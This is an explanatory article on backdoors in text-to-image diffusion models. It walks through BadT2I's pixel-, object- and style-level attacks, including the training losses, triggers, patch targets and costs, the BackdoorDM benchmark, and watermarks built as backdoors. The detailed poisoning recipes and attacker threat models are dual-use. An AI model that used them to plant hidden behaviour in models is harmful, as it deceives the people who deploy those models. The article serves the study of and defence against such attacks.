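# Pixel-level backdoors in image generation models, compared with object and style backdoors

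## Image generators, backdoors and the levels at which an output can be altered

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has secretly trained into the generator. Ordinary prompts still give ordinary pictures, but when the input contains a hidden signal, the trigger, the generator produces something the attacker chose, the target. A backdoor can alter the picture at different levels. A pixel-level backdoor puts a fixed pattern of pixels, such as a small emblem in one corner, into every triggered picture regardless of the prompt. An object-level backdoor replaces one kind of object with another, such as dogs with cats, and a style-level backdoor changes the look of the whole picture, for example by removing the colour.

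Most of the evidence on how these levels compare comes from two papers. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BadT2I attack framework and the division into pixel, object and style backdoors. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that evaluated nine attacks, including BadT2I's, with common measures. Both papers study diffusion models, and what a backdoor can do to an image depends on how these models generate it.

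### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise, and its training begins with the opposite operation. Add a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every pixel of a photograph, shrink the photograph's own contribution slightly, and repeat. After enough rounds nothing recognisable remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 rounds and let the variance of the added noise rise from 0.0001 in the first round to 0.02 in the last. A trainer need not run the rounds one by one, because many small doses of Gaussian noise amount to one larger dose. The picture after $t$ rounds is

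$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean photograph, $\epsilon$ is a single draw of noise the size of the photograph, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, describe $x_t$ as a mixture of signal and noise in which $t$ sets the proportions.

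The network learns to find the noise in the mixture. Each training step picks a photograph, a random $t$ and a fresh $\epsilon$, mixes them by the formula above, and feeds the result to the network together with $t$. The network, $\epsilon_\theta$, returns a guess at the noise. The loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over all the random choices:

$$L_{\text{simple}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

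Ho and colleagues derived this loss from an objective that weights each $t$ differently, and found that dropping the weights gave better pictures. The loss contains no term for what a picture should show, which matters to a would-be attacker. The network learns to denoise towards images like the ones the trainer supplies, even if those are photographs with an emblem in the corner.

Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and applies the following step for $t = T$ down to 1:

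$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise for round $t$. Each step estimates the noise, subtracts part of it, rescales the result and, except in the last step, adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so the starting noise is an input to the model, like a prompt, and an attacker can hide a trigger in it.

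### The parts of Stable Diffusion

A plain model of this kind generates random images that resemble its training images. Stable Diffusion, a family of openly published generators that first appeared in 2022, adds control by text and does the denoising in a compressed space. Many newer generators replace parts of this design. Zhai and colleagues ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though they state that their attack also suits other conditional diffusion models. Lin and colleagues used version 1.5 for most of their text-to-image tests.

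The compression comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They observed that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that viewers hardly perceive, and that a diffusion model working on raw pixels uses computation on all of it. They therefore first train an image encoder, which compresses a picture into a smaller block of numbers called the latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into a picture. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the first versions, the encoder divides height and width by eight and outputs four channels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours therefore becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, with 48 times fewer numbers. The noising, loss and denoising loop are the same as above, with the latent $z$ in place of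 the picture $x$, and the decoder runs once at the end.

To show an emblem, a backdoored Stable Diffusion model has to generate, for each image, a new latent that decodes into it. The part of the model that does the denoising never handles pixels, and nothing in it pastes the emblem onto a finished picture. The encoder and decoder also lose information, according to the model card, so a "fixed" pattern is a close reproduction of the attacker's original. The natural score is therefore its distance from that original, and Zhai and colleagues use the mean squared error between the intended patch and the generated one.

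A text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a fragment of a word). Stable Diffusion 1's developers took this encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and left it unchanged while they trained the rest. The denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again. It predicts the noise from the noisy latent, the step number $t$ and the text vectors.

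Text and picture meet in the U-Net's cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, the queries, come from positions in the latent. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. For each position, the softmax turns the matches between its query and all the keys into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between the text and regions of the image. A single token can affect only one corner of the image or all of it.

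The remaining ingredient is guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Dhariwal and Nichol had steered diffusion models with a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for one. During training they randomly withheld the condition, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it; for Stable Diffusion 1.4 the developers dropped the text 10 per cent of the time. At generation the network makes both predictions and the sampler extrapolates from one through the other:

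$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $c$ stands for the text vectors, $\varnothing$ for an absent prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. With $s = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction for the prompt; the example code in the model card sets $s$ to 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with $w = s - 1$.) Guidance multiplies the difference the text makes to the prediction, including the effect of any trigger in the text.

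### Trigger and target

A backdoor is an attack made during training, whereas an adversarial example changes the model's input but not the model. Backdoors also differ from cruder data poisoning, which aims to make the model worse. A backdoored model has to perform well on clean prompts, which don't contain the trigger, so that its owner has no reason to discard it. A triggered prompt is a clean prompt with the trigger added.

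Backdoors in image generators are older than backdoors in diffusion models. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in autoencoders and GANs, which they present as the first of their kind. An autoencoder compresses an image and restores it. Theirs did so faithfully unless the input photograph contained a small coloured square, in which case it returned a preset image or, in another version, the inverse of the input. A GAN (generative adversarial network) trains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Salem and colleagues trained a generator against two discriminators, one with normal images and one with the kind of images the attacker wanted. They triggered the backdoor by setting the last number in the list to −100, far outside the range of normal sampling. On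 a dataset of celebrity faces, the trigger was meant to make the generator produce only images from the female class.

In the autoencoder the trigger is a patch of pixels, and in the GAN it is one number in a list. The trigger and target are chosen separately, so either trigger could in principle be paired with a fixed image or a change of subject. The term "pixel-level" refers only to the target. It is easy to misread because backdoors in image classifiers commonly use a pattern of pixels as the trigger. In BadT2I's pixel-level attack, the standard trigger is a zero-width space, a text character that is invisible on screen but that the text encoder still registers, and the patch appears only in the output.

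BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, which Lin and colleagues credit with starting research on backdoors in diffusion models, attack models that take no prompt, so the trigger has to go into the starting noise. In the benchmark's version of BadDiffusion, a grey box in the noise makes the model produce a preset picture of a cat. In a related attack on a text-to-image model, the words "latte coffee" in the prompt trigger the preset picture.

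### One prompt and five targets

An image generator returns a whole picture, so a backdoor can alter its output in many ways, whereas a backdoor in a classifier can do little except change the label. Zhai and colleagues illustrate their object-level attack with the prompt "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", which would illustrate every other type of target equally well. BadT2I distinguishes three levels of alteration and BackdoorDM five target types, which are related as follows.

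| Kind of target | Picture from the triggered dog prompt | Name in BadT2I | Name in BackdoorDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same preset picture every time, without dog or umbrella | none | ImageFix |
| Patch | The dog in its umbrella, with a preset emblem in one corner | Pixel-Backdoor | ImagePatch |
| Swapped object | A cat in the umbrella | Object-Backdoor | ObjectRep |
| Added object | The dog and a zebra, or three dogs | none | ObjectAdd |
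| Imposed style | The dog in its umbrella, as a black and white photo | Style-Backdoor | StyleAdd |

BadT2I's patches measure 128 by 128 pixels and sit in the upper left of the picture. In a 512 by 512 picture, a patch covers a sixteenth of the area, or 16 by 16 positions in the latent. Zhai and colleagues tried patches showing a detailed landscape, a plain image of the letter M and a smiling face made of lines. BackdoorDM's definition of ImagePatch also includes a faint pattern that the attacker adds over the whole picture.

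A fixed-image backdoor is in one sense a patch that covers the whole frame, but the two deserve separate names because they differ in how much of the prompt the picture still follows. With a patch, most of the picture still has to show what was requested, such as a dog in an umbrella, so one can measure how much of that content remains. A fixed-image backdoor is designed to keep none of it, and Lin and colleagues mark their measure of preserved content as not applicable there. The backdoor that adds an object is their own proposal. They adapted existing attacks to it and show sample pictures, but they don't give the scores they report for the other types.

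Zhai and colleagues trained their dog-to-cat object backdoor on captions with the words "dog" and "dogs". When they gave the model a triggered prompt about a puppy, it drew a kitten. They take this as evidence that the backdoor attaches to the concept of a dog more than the word. This is plausible, but they support it with an example picture and report no success rate for it.

The general formula for backdoor training that Lin and colleagues propose shows a deeper difference between the first two rows of the table and the last three. In the last three, where the attacker swaps an object, adds an object or imposes a style, the target is what a clean copy of the model would draw for a slightly different prompt. If "dog" is replaced with "cat", or "black and white photo" is appended, the clean model produces the attacker's picture. Lin and colleagues therefore classify these attacks by whether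 the edit to the prompt adds, deletes or replaces words. No comparable edit produces a particular landscape in exactly the upper left corner, so for a patch or a fixed image the attacker has to supply the pattern as an image.

The level at which a backdoor alters the output affects how an attacker trains it and which part of the generator is worth attacking. An attacker can train object and style backdoors using a clean copy of the model as the teacher, but has to use doctored pictures to train a backdoor that adds a patch of pixels. An earlier attack by Struppek and colleagues altered only the text encoder. Altering the encoder can make the rest of the model draw roughly what some other text would have produced, which is enough to turn a dog into a cat but poorly suited to producing exact pixels. Zhai and colleagues, who alter the denoising network, criticize the text-encoder attack for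 its limited ability to change the picture.

The levels also differ in where the trigger acts. Zhai and colleagues plotted the cross-attention of the trigger token for a prompt about a dog running across a field. In the model with the patch backdoor, attention concentrated on the region of the patch. In the dog-to-cat model, it focused on the features that distinguish a cat, such as nose, whiskers and ears, and in the black-and-white model it spread over the whole picture. The maps cover only one prompt, but they match what one would expect from the cross-attention formula.

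### Who can plant a backdoor

Few people train a large image generator from scratch. Training Stable Diffusion 1 took 150,000 hours on A100 processors, according to CompVis. Nearly everyone else relies on other people's computers, weights or data, and each of these gives a different attacker a chance to plant a backdoor. The attacker could then get sexual or offensive images past a filter, or make a trusted model produce inflammatory content. A model's owner can also plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark and later use it to show that a copied model is theirs.

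Zhai and colleagues consider two attackers. One is an outsourced trainer, a cloud platform or contractor that trains a model for a client. This attacker controls the training process, including the loss and the number of steps, and returns the finished weights. The attacker does not know which prompts the client will use to test or run the model, so the backdoor must stay inactive on ordinary prompts.

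The other attacker is a publisher of weights, who backdoors a model and releases it as clean. Until release, this attacker has the same freedom as the contractor. Afterwards, the user may fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own pictures, and the attacker can't control that. A backdoor that fades after a few thousand steps of ordinary fine-tuning would be of little use to a publisher, but the fading doesn't matter to a contractor whose client deploys the model as delivered.

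An attacker who can only contribute training data has much less control. This attacker places altered images, captions or both where an honest trainer will collect them, but cannot inspect the trained model before its release or change the loss, for example by adding a term that keeps the model close to a clean copy. The share of altered examples, called the poisoning ratio, also has to stay small to avoid notice. BackdoorDM includes one attack of this kind, BiBadDiff by Pan and colleagues, whose target is a patch. BadT2I requires a modified training loss, which only someone who runs the training can supply, so it does not belong in this category even though its paper's title includes the words "data poisoning".

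## How a pixel-level backdoor is trained into a text-to-image model

An attacker has to teach the model to add an emblem to the picture when the prompt contains the trigger and to generate pictures normally when it doesn't. Pixel-Backdoor, the patch attack in BadT2I (Zhai et al.), uses a separate loss for each behaviour and trains the model on a weighted sum of the two. It fine-tunes the pretrained denoising network and leaves the rest of Stable Diffusion unchanged.

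### The two losses

The raw material is a set of ordinary pictures with captions. Zhai and colleagues used LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+, a subset of the LAION collection of captioned web images. To make a poisoned example, the attacker pastes the patch into a picture and puts the trigger at the start of its caption. The caption still describes the rest of the picture. Let $z_p$ be the latent of the patched picture, $z_{p,t}$ the same latent after $t$ rounds of noise, and $c_{tr}$ the text vectors of the triggered caption. The backdoor loss is

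$$L_{\text{Bkd}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_p,\,c_{tr},\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{p,t},t,c_{tr}) - \epsilon\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Apart from the doctored inputs, this is the ordinary loss for training a latent diffusion model.

An attacker who used only this loss would soon have a conspicuous model. Every example contains the patch, so the network can reduce its error just as well by always generating the patch, trigger or no trigger. The regularisation loss prevents this:

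$$L_{\text{Reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ and $c$ come from an unpatched picture and its original caption, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the teacher model, a frozen copy of the clean denoising network. The overall loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{Bkd}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{Reg}}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues set it to 0.5 except where they studied its effect.

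The backdoor loss compares the network's prediction with the noise actually added during training, whereas the regularisation loss compares it with the teacher's prediction. Using the real noise for the clean pairs too would be ordinary fine-tuning, and the model would drift towards the pictures in the attacker's own collection. The network and its teacher are identical at the first step, so the regularisation loss and its gradient are both zero. The loss takes effect only once training on patched pictures has moved the network away from the clean copy, and it then counteracts the changes that affect clean prompts. The teacher also gives a steadier signal, because a copy can match its teacher, but no network can predict the noise in a picture exactly, so a loss against the real noise never reaches zero. However, the attacker has to keep a second network in memory and run it at every step.

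### One photograph through a training step

For example, an attacker starts with a photograph of a dog in an overturned umbrella, 512 pixels square, and a caption that describes it. The attacker pastes the emblem over the upper left corner of the photograph. The image encoder then turns the edited image into a latent, where the emblem takes up about 256 of the 4,096 positions. The emblem's border is slightly blurred in the latent because the encoder computes each position from a neighbourhood of pixels, which at the border includes both emblem and photograph.

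The training program now draws a random $t$ and a block of noise and mixes the noise into the latent. Suppose that $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25 for this $t$. The latent then enters the mixture with weight 0.5 and the noise with weight 0.866. Consider a single number in the emblem's region, and say that its clean value is 1.2 and the noise drawn for it is −0.4. The network receives

$$0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.866 \times (-0.4) \approx 0.254$$

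If the network has learned that the emblem belongs there, it can in effect subtract 0.5 × 1.2, divide by 0.866 and recover −0.4 exactly. The clean network has not learned to put an emblem there. If it instead estimates 0.2 for that position, for grass behind the dog, the same calculation gives 0.177 and a squared error of about 0.33. Training reduces this error by changing the weights so that the prediction in that corner depends on the trigger.

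For any position, the best possible prediction of the noise is

$$\frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\bar z_0}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\bar z_0$ is the average of all the clean latents that fit the noisy latent and the prompt. For the dog, this average depends on the caption, the pose, the light and whatever already shows through the noise. For the emblem it is the same 1,024 numbers in every triggered example (256 positions with four numbers each), whatever the caption describes. The network has to learn a constant and the condition under which to use it.

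The examples with heavy noise matter most. When $t$ is small, the emblem shows through, and even the clean network can remove much of the noise without the trigger. When $t$ is large, almost nothing of the emblem is left in the latent, and only the trigger indicates that it should be there. Generation also starts this way, from noise that contains no emblem, so the network has to introduce one. Zhai and colleagues show the intermediate stages of generation for their backdoored models, in which the target takes shape gradually.

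Fifteen sixteenths of the squared-error terms in the backdoor loss come from latent values outside the corner that holds the emblem. There, the network is denoising an ordinary photograph with a matching caption, so the poisoned examples also train the model to follow the prompt when the trigger is present. This is why the dog and its umbrella still appear in a triggered picture.

To compute the regularisation loss, the training program can use the same photograph without the emblem and with its original caption. The backdoored network and the teacher each predict the noise in the photograph, and the loss measures the difference between their predictions. The program then adds the two losses with equal weight and updates the backdoored network.

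For this attack, Zhai and colleagues trained the model for 2,000 steps in batches of 16, or 32,000 examples in total. They reported that this took under two hours on four A100 processors, or at most eight processor-hours, compared with 150,000 for training Stable Diffusion 1. Lin and colleagues recorded about seven hours for their own run of the attack, which used only 500 poisoned pictures. A hobbyist could afford to rent a machine for either run.

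### Choosing the pattern

The backdoor loss works with any image as the patch. Zhai and colleagues tried the landscape, the letter M and the line-drawn face. The landscape contains the most information, but it disturbed the model least and was not the hardest to learn. On clean prompts, the untouched model had an FID of 12.97, compared with 13.00 for the model with the landscape backdoor, 13.30 for the one with the face and 13.44 for the one with the letter. A classifier trained to spot the patch found it in 97.8 per cent of triggered pictures for the landscape, 98.8 for the letter and 88.5 for the face.

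A photographic landscape may be close to what the network already draws, while flat shapes and thin lines are further from it. The face's lower score may also come partly from measurement, because the image decoder loses fine detail and a classifier has less information when the target consists of a few lines. Both explanations are guesses. The FID differences are under half a point, and three patterns are too few to separate the effect of detail from that of subject or contrast. The results do show that an attacker doesn't need to simplify a pattern to make it work.

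The model reproduces the patch closely but not exactly. Lin and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.0087 between the intended patch and the generated one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 9 per cent of the range. An emblem is still easy to recognise with that much error, but a machine might not be able to read a pattern such as a dense barcode.

### How much training, and what the teacher adds

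Zhai and colleagues tracked the patch attack from 1,000 to 8,000 training steps. The patch became more exact up to about 2,000 steps and then stopped improving, whereas their object and style backdoors needed about 8,000. They conclude that diffusion models learn pixel information faster than semantic information. This is reasonable, since a constant target should be quick to learn. But the patch attack trains the model on doctored pictures and real noise, while the other two train it on a teacher model's predictions, so some of the difference in speed may come from the method.

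They also planted all three kinds of backdoor in one model, each with its own trigger, and used only a tenth of the training for the patch. Over 8,000 steps with batches of 32, that is about 25,600 examples, somewhat fewer than in the separate attack. The patch still appeared in 98.1 per cent of the pictures with its trigger, so it can be trained alongside other backdoors.

When training continued past convergence, the patch model's FID on clean prompts gradually got slightly worse, which didn't happen with the object and style models. Zhai and colleagues suspect that changing pixels shifts the distribution of the images the model generates. The patch attack's backdoor loss may also contribute. It compares predictions with real noise, so it never reaches zero and keeps changing the weights after the model has learned the patch. In the object and style attacks, both loss terms compare predictions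 with a teacher model's, so both can settle. Lin and colleagues' measurements show the same ordering, though not the same size of effect. On clean prompts, their patch model had an FID of 21.34, their style model 19.00 and their object model 17.95.

Zhai and colleagues tested whether the teacher helps by also training the patch backdoor with plain poisoning, which uses only the ordinary loss on a mixture of clean pairs and patched, triggered pairs. They varied the poisoning ratio for plain poisoning and $\lambda$ for the models trained with the regularisation loss, and trained every model for 4,000 steps. Raising either setting made the patch more exact. Under plain poisoning, the FID first fell and then rose as the ratio increased, while with the regularisation loss it hardly changed as $\lambda$ increased. The regularised models had better FID and lower mean squared error throughout.

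The better FID is expected, because the teacher is there to preserve the model's normal output. The more exact patch is surprising, since a term that limits change to the model might be expected to interfere with learning the patch. One likely cause is the number of patched pictures. With a poisoning ratio of 0.1, only one example in ten contains the patch. In the regularised loss as Zhai and colleagues write it, patched examples contribute to every step and $\lambda$ changes only their weight, so a ratio of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 don't give the model the same exposure to the patch. The ablation is therefore good evidence that the whole recipe beats plain poisoning, but weaker evidence that the teacher itself makes the patch more exact. The gap is wider in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, where BiBadDiff, which can only poison data, had a mean squared error of 0.2353 for its patch, though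 it differs from BadT2I in other ways too.

### Watermarks that work as backdoors

The same training can help a model's owner detect copying. A company that releases a model may later suspect that someone else's paid service runs on a copy. It can't inspect the service's weights, but it can send prompts and look at the pictures. If a secret prompt produces a picture that only the company's model would generate, the company has evidence of copying.

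Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, built such a watermark for Stable Diffusion at about the same time as BadT2I. Their trigger is the prompt "[V]", a string with almost no meaning to the model, and their targets are whole pictures: a well-known photograph of a woman called Lena, a photograph of a puppet, some words, and a QR code. In the terms used here these are fixed-image backdoors. Zhao and colleagues fine-tune the model with

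$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\eta_t\,\lVert x_\theta^t(\alpha_t\tilde x + \sigma_t\epsilon,\;\tilde c) - \tilde x\rVert^2\,\right] + \lambda\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert_1$$

where $\tilde x$ is the watermark picture and $\tilde c$ the trigger prompt. They write the network, $x_\theta^t$, as predicting the clean picture instead of the noise, which carries the same information. In this formula $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are simply the proportions of picture and noise, and $\eta_t$ is a weight for each $t$. The first term averages over noise but not over pictures, because there is only one picture and one prompt. Fine-tuning took 15 minutes on four processors, which is cheap enough for an owner to give every customer's copy a different picture, like a serial number.

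The second term serves the same purpose as BadT2I's regularisation loss but is cruder. It sums the absolute differences between the new weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\hat\theta$. The owner needs neither training data nor a teacher for this, but the penalty treats all changes to the weights alike, including those that don't affect ordinary pictures, so $\lambda$ has to be chosen carefully. When Zhao and colleagues left the penalty out, the model produced only crude pictures for clean prompts. When they made it too strong, the trigger produced something that resembled a QR code but didn't work as one. With $\lambda = 10^{-3}$, the code could be scanned and the model still drew well. A QR code is a stricter test than an emblem because a phone has to be able to read it.

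A later comparison suggests that the penalty reduces image quality more than a teacher does. *SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an FID of 16.24 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 19.07 with Zhao and colleagues' watermark, and 16.72 with its own watermark, which uses a teacher. The comparison may be unfair to the older method, because the supplement to *SleeperMark* (2025) reports setting $\lambda$ to $10^{-7}$, far below the value that Zhao and colleagues recommend for the QR code. A weak penalty would cause this kind of damage, but the two programs may scale the penalty differently, so the two values are not necessarily comparable.

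### Patterns hidden from the eye

Every target so far has been visible to a person, but an owner's watermark doesn't need to be if a program can detect it. Zhao and colleagues also made watermarks of this kind, for small models that take no prompt. They trained one network to hide a string of bits in a picture and another to read it back, hid the same string in all the training pictures, and then trained a diffusion model on them. When the string was 64 bits long, the second network recovered more than 99 per cent of the bits from the pictures the model generated. This is not a backdoor, because the mark appears in every picture without a trigger, but it shows that a diffusion model can learn a faint pattern as well as an emblem.

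The faint pattern reduced picture quality, and longer strings did more damage. Artefacts were visible at 32 by 32 pixels, but the damage was much smaller at 64 by 64. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger pictures have more room to hide bits. They also concluded that the string sits in the fine detail, which a diffusion model settles late in generation. On 64-pixel faces, though, the string was almost fully readable before the halfway point: accuracy in reading it was 0.50 (chance) at step 2 of 18, 0.89 at step 5 and 0.995 at step 8.

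Wang and colleagues combined the hidden string with a trigger. They first trained an encoder that turns a 48-bit message into a fixed block of numbers $\delta$, the same size as a latent, and a decoder that reads the message back from a picture. The training penalised both wrong bits and visible changes, so the encoder learned a $\delta$ that the owner can add to any latent without changing the picture's appearance much. Fitting $\delta$ to each picture would have hidden it better, but they kept it constant because earlier watermarking studies had found that diffusion models learn more consistent patterns more easily. The emblem in the corner is also easier to learn because it is consistent.

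In the second stage they train the denoising network to add $\delta$ when the prompt begins with the trigger, "*[Z]&". From any single prediction of the noise one can calculate what the finished latent would be if that prediction were right. Call this estimate $\hat z_\theta$ for the network in training and $\hat z_{\text{clean}}$ for the teacher, with $y$ for a clean prompt and $y_{tr}$ for the triggered one. The loss is the average of

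$$\eta\,w_1(t)\,\lVert \hat z_\theta(y_{tr}) - (\hat z_{\text{clean}}(y_{tr})+\delta)\rVert^2 + w_2(t)\,\lVert \hat z_\theta(y_{tr}) - \hat z_{\text{clean}}(y_{tr})\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat z_\theta(y) - \hat z_{\text{clean}}(y)\rVert^2$$

The last term is BadT2I's regularisation loss in another form. The first two apply to triggered prompts, and each matters most at different noise levels. The weight $w_1$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and falls towards 0 as $t$ rises past 250, and $w_2$ does the reverse. The triggered model therefore behaves like the clean one for most of the generation and adds $\delta$ only towards the end, when the picture's content is settled. This timing wouldn't work for an emblem, because the model would already have drawn something else in the corner.

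With this loss, an attacker can train a patch into the model without the doctored pictures that BadT2I seems to imply are necessary. At this stage, Wang and colleagues train only on pictures that a model generated from 10,000 prompts. Someone still has to supply the pattern, but it is added as a number to the teacher's output instead of being included in the training pictures.

Wang and colleagues report that the decoder correctly read 99.24 per cent of the bits in triggered pictures. They count a picture as marked only if enough bits match that an unmarked picture would pass less than once in a million times, which by their formula means at least 41 of the 48 bits. Of the triggered pictures, 99.9 per cent passed. After strong JPEG compression, the decoder still read 98 per cent of the bits correctly.

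The mark also survived 2,000 steps of fine-tuning towards a cartoon style. At least 98 per cent of triggered pictures still passed, while Zhao and colleagues' watermark had become undetectable. In the *SleeperMark* supplement, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the older watermark is lost because the model learns it as one picture for one prompt, much as it would learn any new subject, and later subjects interfere with it. Their own trigger does the same thing to every picture, so its effect would depend less on what the model knows about subjects. BadT2I's patch also works the same way on every picture, and it too survived ordinary fine-tuning. Xie, Min and colleagues (2025), in *RoMa*, still name fine-tuning as the weak point of existing watermarks and propose a training method to counter it.

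A pixel-level target can be invisible, as long as it is constant enough for the model to learn and distinct enough for a person or a program to detect. In SleeperMark, the constant is a change $\delta$ in the latent. The image decoder isn't linear, so the same $\delta$ changes the pixels somewhat differently in each picture. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to DeepFloyd-IF, which generates pixels directly, the fixed pattern was easier to see, and they had to train an additional network to help conceal it. An invisible target suits an owner who wants proof of ownership, but it is no use to an attacker who wants people to see an offensive emblem.

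Other tests may still detect a mark that people can't see. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both watermarks as a thief might. They generated several pictures from a triggered prompt, measured how much the pictures differed, and compared this with the same prompt without its trigger. Zhao and colleagues' watermark scored 93.30 per cent on this test, because its trigger always produces the same picture. SleeperMark scored 2.45 per cent, because its triggered pictures are as varied as any others. Both triggers stood out in the text of the prompt.

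However, the picture test measures variety, so a visible target can also pass it. Suppose that BadT2I's patch is identical in every triggered picture and the rest varies as usual. The patch covers a sixteenth of the area, so the average difference between pictures would fall by about a sixteenth, giving a score of around 6 per cent. That is almost as low as the score for SleeperMark's hidden message, although anybody would notice the patch at a glance. A low score is evidence that the trigger leaves most of the picture free to vary, but it is weak evidence that the target is hidden.

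Qi and colleagues' own watermark works without a trigger or a fixed pattern. They train the generator so that a private classifier, itself built from a diffusion model, mislabels the generator's pictures in a chosen way, and they test for an excess of these errors. A verification authority needs a copy of the suspect model's weights to run this test, whereas an owner can check for a triggered watermark by sending prompts.

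## How object and style backdoors are trained

A patch is the same block of numbers in every triggered picture, so an attacker can paste it into the training data. A cat that takes a dog's place is different every time. In "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", the cat has to sit, fit the umbrella and catch the same light, and in a prompt about a dog running across a field it has to run. Pasting one cut-out cat into every training picture would only train another patch. The attacker could repaint each dog as a matching cat, but that means work on every picture. (Black and white is an exception among the usual targets, since any image editor can remove colour.)

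The clean model, however, already draws the right picture for a slightly edited prompt. The attacker therefore needs the backdoored model to treat the triggered prompt as the clean model treats this edited one, the target prompt. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, a different group from the one behind SleeperMark, write this aim as

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f^*}\,\lVert f^*(y\oplus y_{tr}) - f(y\oplus y_{ta})\rVert^2$$

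Here $f$ is the clean model, $f^*$ the backdoored one, $y$ the rest of the prompt, $y_{tr}$ the trigger and $y_{ta}$ the words for the target. A model turns a prompt into an image in several stages, and most of the attacks below differ in the stage at which they make the two models' outputs match.

### Cat pictures with dog captions

BadT2I's Object-Backdoor makes the models agree at the last stage, the noise prediction. Zhai and colleagues searched the captions in their LAION subset for "dog" or "dogs" and for "cat" or "cats", and took 250 captioned pictures of each animal. They then changed the captions of the cat pictures. If $z_b$ is the latent of a cat picture and $c_b$ the text vectors of its caption, then $c_{b\Rightarrow a,tr}$ stands for the same caption with the word for cat changed to the word for dog and the trigger added. The backdoor loss is

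$$L_{\text{Bkd-Obj}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_b,\,c_b,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{b,t},t,c_{b\Rightarrow a,tr}) - \hat\epsilon(z_{b,t},t,c_b)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Suppose a picture has the caption "a cat asleep on a sofa". The training program adds noise to the picture's latent and gives the same noisy latent to the teacher and the backdoored network. The teacher gets the true caption, while the backdoored network gets the trigger and "a dog asleep on a sofa". Training then moves the backdoored network's prediction towards the teacher's.

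Swapping a word in a caption is much easier than swapping an animal in a photograph. Cat pictures also suit the way the model generates images. At first the latent is almost pure noise, and the prompt determines what it will become. Some steps later it contains a half-formed cat, which the network has to finish even though the prompt contains the word "dog". Training on noisy cat pictures with triggered dog captions prepares the network for both situations, while noisy dog pictures would prepare it only for the first.

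The regularisation loss uses the 250 dog pictures, with latents $z_a$ and their original captions $c_a$:

$$L_{\text{Reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_a,\,c_a,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{a,t},t,c_a) - \hat\epsilon(z_{a,t},t,c_a)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

$$L_{\text{Obj}} = \lambda L_{\text{Bkd-Obj}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{Reg}}$$

Zhai and colleagues mix the two sets, draw examples from them at random and again set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The second loss keeps the model generating dogs from dog prompts that lack the trigger. Neither loss covers a triggered prompt about a boat or a clean prompt about a cat, so the training does not directly preserve the model's output for such prompts.

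The teacher matters more here than in the patch attack. Training takes 8,000 steps with 16 examples each, so it uses each of the 500 pairs 256 times on average. A network that learned from the real noise would gradually memorise those 250 cats. The teacher's predictions instead reflect what the clean model learned about cats from its own, far larger training set. The attacker's pictures only supply latents on which to compare the two networks. Zhai and colleagues say they use a teacher to avoid this overfitting.

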